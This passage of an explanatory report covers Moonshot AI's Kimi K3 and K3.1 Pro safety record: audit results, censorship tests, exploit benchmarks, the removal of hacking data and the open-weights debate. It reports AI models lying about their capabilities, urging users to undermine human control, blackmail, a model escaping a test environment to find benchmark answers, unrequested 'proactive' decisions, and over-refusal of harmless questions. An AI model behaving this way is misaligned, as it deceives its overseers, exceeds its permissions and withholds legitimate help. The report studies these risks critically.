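| Honesty score, out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade a user in favour of undermining human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

The blackmail result for the outside host is a range because two grading methods gave different results. The honesty test checks whether a model tells the truth when it has an incentive not to. Agents can face such incentives in their work, and AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) describes a case where agents running on models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek lied about their capabilities.

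K3 looks much safer on Moonshot's service in the first three rows, but Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning together, so the audit can't show how much each contributed. The cause is clearer in the last row, which covers harmless questions that only sound dangerous. The filter returned blank answers to most of them, and without it K3 refused very few. Anyone who tested K3 only through Moonshot might have concluded that the model itself was far too cautious.

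This is a small audit by one researcher. Each test was a single exchange in which K3 had no tools, unlike the long tasks that Moonshot designed it for. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but differences this large are hard to dismiss. They mean that a good result on Moonshot's service may not hold when another company hosts the same model.

### Political censorship

CAISI tested K2 Thinking for political censorship in late 2025. It asked the model questions in four languages and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. On average, the Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points, the English answers with about 7%, and the Spanish and Arabic answers with very few. The Chinese-language result was about the same as that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

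Political censorship and protection against dangerous misuse are separate properties, although both can involve a model declining to answer. Whether a model repeats the official line on Taiwan, for example, doesn't show whether it would write an exploit for a cyberattack. K2 Thinking's censorship scores, which are higher in Chinese than in English, are therefore not evidence that it is either safe or dangerous.

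Chinese companies also have a regulatory reason to work on their models' political answers. According to The Next Web, they must pass a content security assessment before launching a model to the public, and enforcement has focused on content such as deepfakes, fraud and disinformation. A company can work hard to satisfy these rules without making its model any more likely to refuse to attack a network.

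K2 Thinking gave noticeably different answers depending on the language of the question. CAISI did not establish whether this came from Moonshot's post-training or from the Chinese text the model was trained on. The difference may still matter for safety, because if the model's refusals of dangerous requests also vary by language, testing only in English could miss weaknesses that a user writing in Chinese would find.

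## What has Moonshot promised and done about safety?

Moonshot has made very few public promises about safety. It appears to have no published frontier safety policy, and it did not sign the main international commitments in 2024. Its most substantial step came in October 2026, when it removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and published a comparison showing the effect. By Moonshot's own figures, the effect was small, and K3.1 Pro is still much better at hacking than K3.

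### Commitments and legal duties

A frontier safety policy lists the dangerous capabilities an AI company tests for, usually including cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. For each capability, it sets a threshold and describes the safeguards the company must have in place before releasing a model that crosses it. A good policy also specifies who decides and when the company would hold a model back altogether.

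A safety policy is most useful when a company writes it before seeing the test results. Moonshot published a hacking score of 81% for K3.1 Pro but had not said in advance what score would be too high, so outsiders can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release. This matters more for Moonshot than for a company with closed models because Moonshot can't withdraw open weights after a mistake.

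At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set such thresholds and publish them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company on the original list. Moonshot's absence was not very surprising then, when it was a fourteen-month-old company with a closed chatbot. It is more notable now that Moonshot publishes some of the most capable open weights in the world.

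The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades AI companies on safety in a regular index. Its Summer 2026 edition covered nine companies and left Moonshot out. The institute assesses only a limited number of companies, so the omission is not a failing grade. Moonshot would probably lose marks for lacking a published policy, but the index can't be used to compare the rest of its practices with those of its competitors.

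Moonshot has legal duties in China. The country's 2023 interim rules on generative AI require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of other people's rights. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

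These checks mostly concern the content of a chatbot's answers, not skills such as hacking. They apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a foreign company that hosts a downloaded Kimi model for customers elsewhere doesn't have to repeat them.

### What Moonshot has published about its tests

*Kimi K2*, the 2025 technical report, describes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The team used an automated tool to write prompts about harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security, and compared K2's answers with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. K2 handled most plainly worded prompts well but did much worse against some of the more persistent attacks. The tests measured K2's willingness to assist, but not how much its assistance would help someone planning an attack, which is the main question in most frontier safety policies.

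Moonshot published more about K3's abilities, but it did so late. It opened K3 to users on 16 July 2026 through its apps and its API, the service that lets other software use the model, and promised the weights by 27 July. Its launch post compares K3 with rivals on many benchmarks but gives no safety test results. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July. Moonshot released the weights and a 47-page technical report on 27 July.

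Moonshot released the weights eleven days after the launch, which gave the two governments time to run some tests. But Moonshot said the delay was to work with hosting companies and open-source developers on making the rollout reliable. The government findings came four days before the weights were released, leaving little time for anyone to act on them, and Moonshot kept to the date it had already announced.

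The results of Moonshot's own hacking tests therefore reached the public too late to affect the release. In those tests, K3 found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but it was weaker at turning flaws into attacks. Moonshot reported that K3 produced no working exploit on 75% of the tasks that required gaining higher privileges on a computer through the kernel, the core of the operating system. K3 often got partway and could not finish, chose a poor strategy against the system's defences, or got stuck in loops while debugging. Sometimes it submitted an exploit without properly checking that it worked.

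The other 25% matters because K3 had not achieved arbitrary code execution on any of 41 browser flaws in the government tests. The two results don't contradict each other, since the targets and test conditions were different. But someone who had read only the government assessment would have thought that K3 could not write a complete exploit, when Moonshot had evidence that it sometimes could.

The launch post contains one warning about K3's behaviour, under the heading "Excessive proactiveness". Because Moonshot trained K3 heavily on long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advised developers who need firm limits on an agent to write them into its instructions. The disclosure is useful, but it leaves customers to deal with the problem. The warning also looks rather mild now, because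 in August, by Constantin's account, K3 escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online.

### Removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro

Filters and trained refusals do little to stop a determined attacker once a model's weights are public. Keeping the model from learning a dangerous skill in the first place works better, because no prompt can bring out an ability the model doesn't have. Moonshot tried to do this with hacking.

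Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first pass over general text and post-training. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which seems generous given that the security tasks were included in its training. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

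Moonshot measured the result on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, with protective measures switched on. It had to achieve arbitrary code execution within three attempts. Moonshot ran the test on the released model and on a version trained without the data removal, and Constantin also gives its figures for K3 and for a rival open model from DeepSeek:

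| Model | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still wrote a working exploit for about four flaws in five. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57 points higher than K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only about a sixth.

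The test was probably also very small. After rounding, the four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 out of 21. That would be a remarkable coincidence with most other numbers of tasks, so Moonshot probably used 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it used 21, the model scored two tasks lower with the data removed, which could easily be luck. With 42 tasks the difference would be four, which is still weak evidence. The jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro is much too large to be luck.

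Outsiders can't repeat the comparison to settle the question. They can download the released model, but Moonshot has published neither the test nor the more capable version. Releasing that version would defeat the purpose of the exercise, but Moonshot could let a body such as UK AISI run both versions confidentially.

Independent testing confirms that K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than K3. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, K3 scored 41% and K3.1 Pro scored 64%. Reports that Moonshot cut its new model's hacking skills are therefore true only in comparison with a version that was never publicly released.

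Moonshot has also not said whether further training would restore what it removed. There is reason to think it would, because K3.1 Pro keeps the general coding ability that exploit writing depends on, and many security exercises are public. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company published tools for running agents at scale along with K3's weights. These tools are useful to safety researchers, but also to people who want to retrain the model for hacking. The main obstacle is that training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes far more hardware than most criminals have. A state or a well-funded group could manage it, but might not think a few more points worth the effort when the released model already scores 81% on this test.

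The exercise is still useful, because few developers have published a comparison of the same model with and without dangerous training data. The modest result also suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from being good at programming. If so, removing the obvious security material will never be enough.

### The release principle

Moonshot also says it aims not to publish open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. Maier reports that the company says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

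This principle is the closest thing Moonshot has to a frontier safety policy. It means that Moonshot should not release an open model that is better at hacking than every closed one. But each time a US company releases a more capable model, the principle allows Moonshot to publish a more capable one a few months later, however dangerous both are. Unlike most frontier safety policies, it does not try to identify a level of ability that is dangerous in itself.

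It also compares only the models' capabilities, not their safeguards. An open model that is slightly less capable but has no filters can make attacks easier without extending the frontier. Defenders would also have only three months to use the closed models to find flaws, write the fixes and get everyone to install them.

Another problem with judging a release by what is already available is that other developers can then judge their own releases against Kimi. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that used K3 as the baseline for judging how much biological risk releasing another model, Beam, would add. Twenty people, ten with each model, tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. The trial involved no laboratory work. The K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4.

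The result is weak evidence about K3's danger, because one person in the K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. The other nine averaged about 1.1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the trial had no group working without a model, so it can't show whether K3 helped anyone more than a search engine would have. The single high score is still concerning, since one capable person can do serious harm and Moonshot's data removal targeted hacking rather than biology.

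The choice of baseline matters more than the scores. If Moonshot justifies a release by comparing it with closed models, and the next developer justifies one by comparing it with Kimi, each release can seem to add almost no risk while the total keeps growing.

### Arguments over releasing the weights

In the summary of its K3 technical report, Moonshot AI says that it released the weights to help future research and speed up the adoption of advanced AI. With K3.1 Pro, it also argued on security grounds that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention, and that powerful abilities should spread gradually instead of staying with a few companies.

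This argument has some merit. Maintainers could fix the 16 new flaws K3 found in their software, and a bank or a ministry may prefer not to send its code to a foreign AI company. Closed models can also hinder legitimate work. When Moonshot AI ran its own coding benchmark on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% of the tasks triggered the model's cyber safeguards, although the benchmark was meant to test programming.

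But the argument is weakest for the systems that Moonshot mentions. Old software gets little attention because nobody is paid to maintain it, so a flaw that a model finds there may stay unfixed for years, and an attacker can run the same model. Moonshot's data removal is also in tension with its case for defenders. Finding a flaw and exploiting it require much of the same knowledge, so if the removal did weaken K3.1 Pro as an attacker, it probably also made the model somewhat less useful to defenders.

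In the week that Moonshot released K3's weights, 25 companies published an open letter supporting open models and urging the US Congress not to restrict them prematurely. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* lists NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and IBM among the signatories. The letter was about open models in general, not Kimi. Some signatories have an obvious commercial interest, such as NVIDIA, which sells the chips that people need to run models like K3. The government tests still gave their position some support, because K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking.

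AISI drew a different lesson from the gap between open and closed models, warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reported. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a head start of a few months helps defenders enough to make up for losing control of the model.

The Chinese government may limit what Moonshot can release. About a week before K3.1 Pro came out, the government proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. The proposal probably doesn't explain the data removal, which Moonshot must have carried out during training, before the proposal appeared. If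 the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, though, Moonshot could need to show Chinese officials that its next open model is not a hacking tool, and an unpublished test with a score of 81% would be weak evidence of that.
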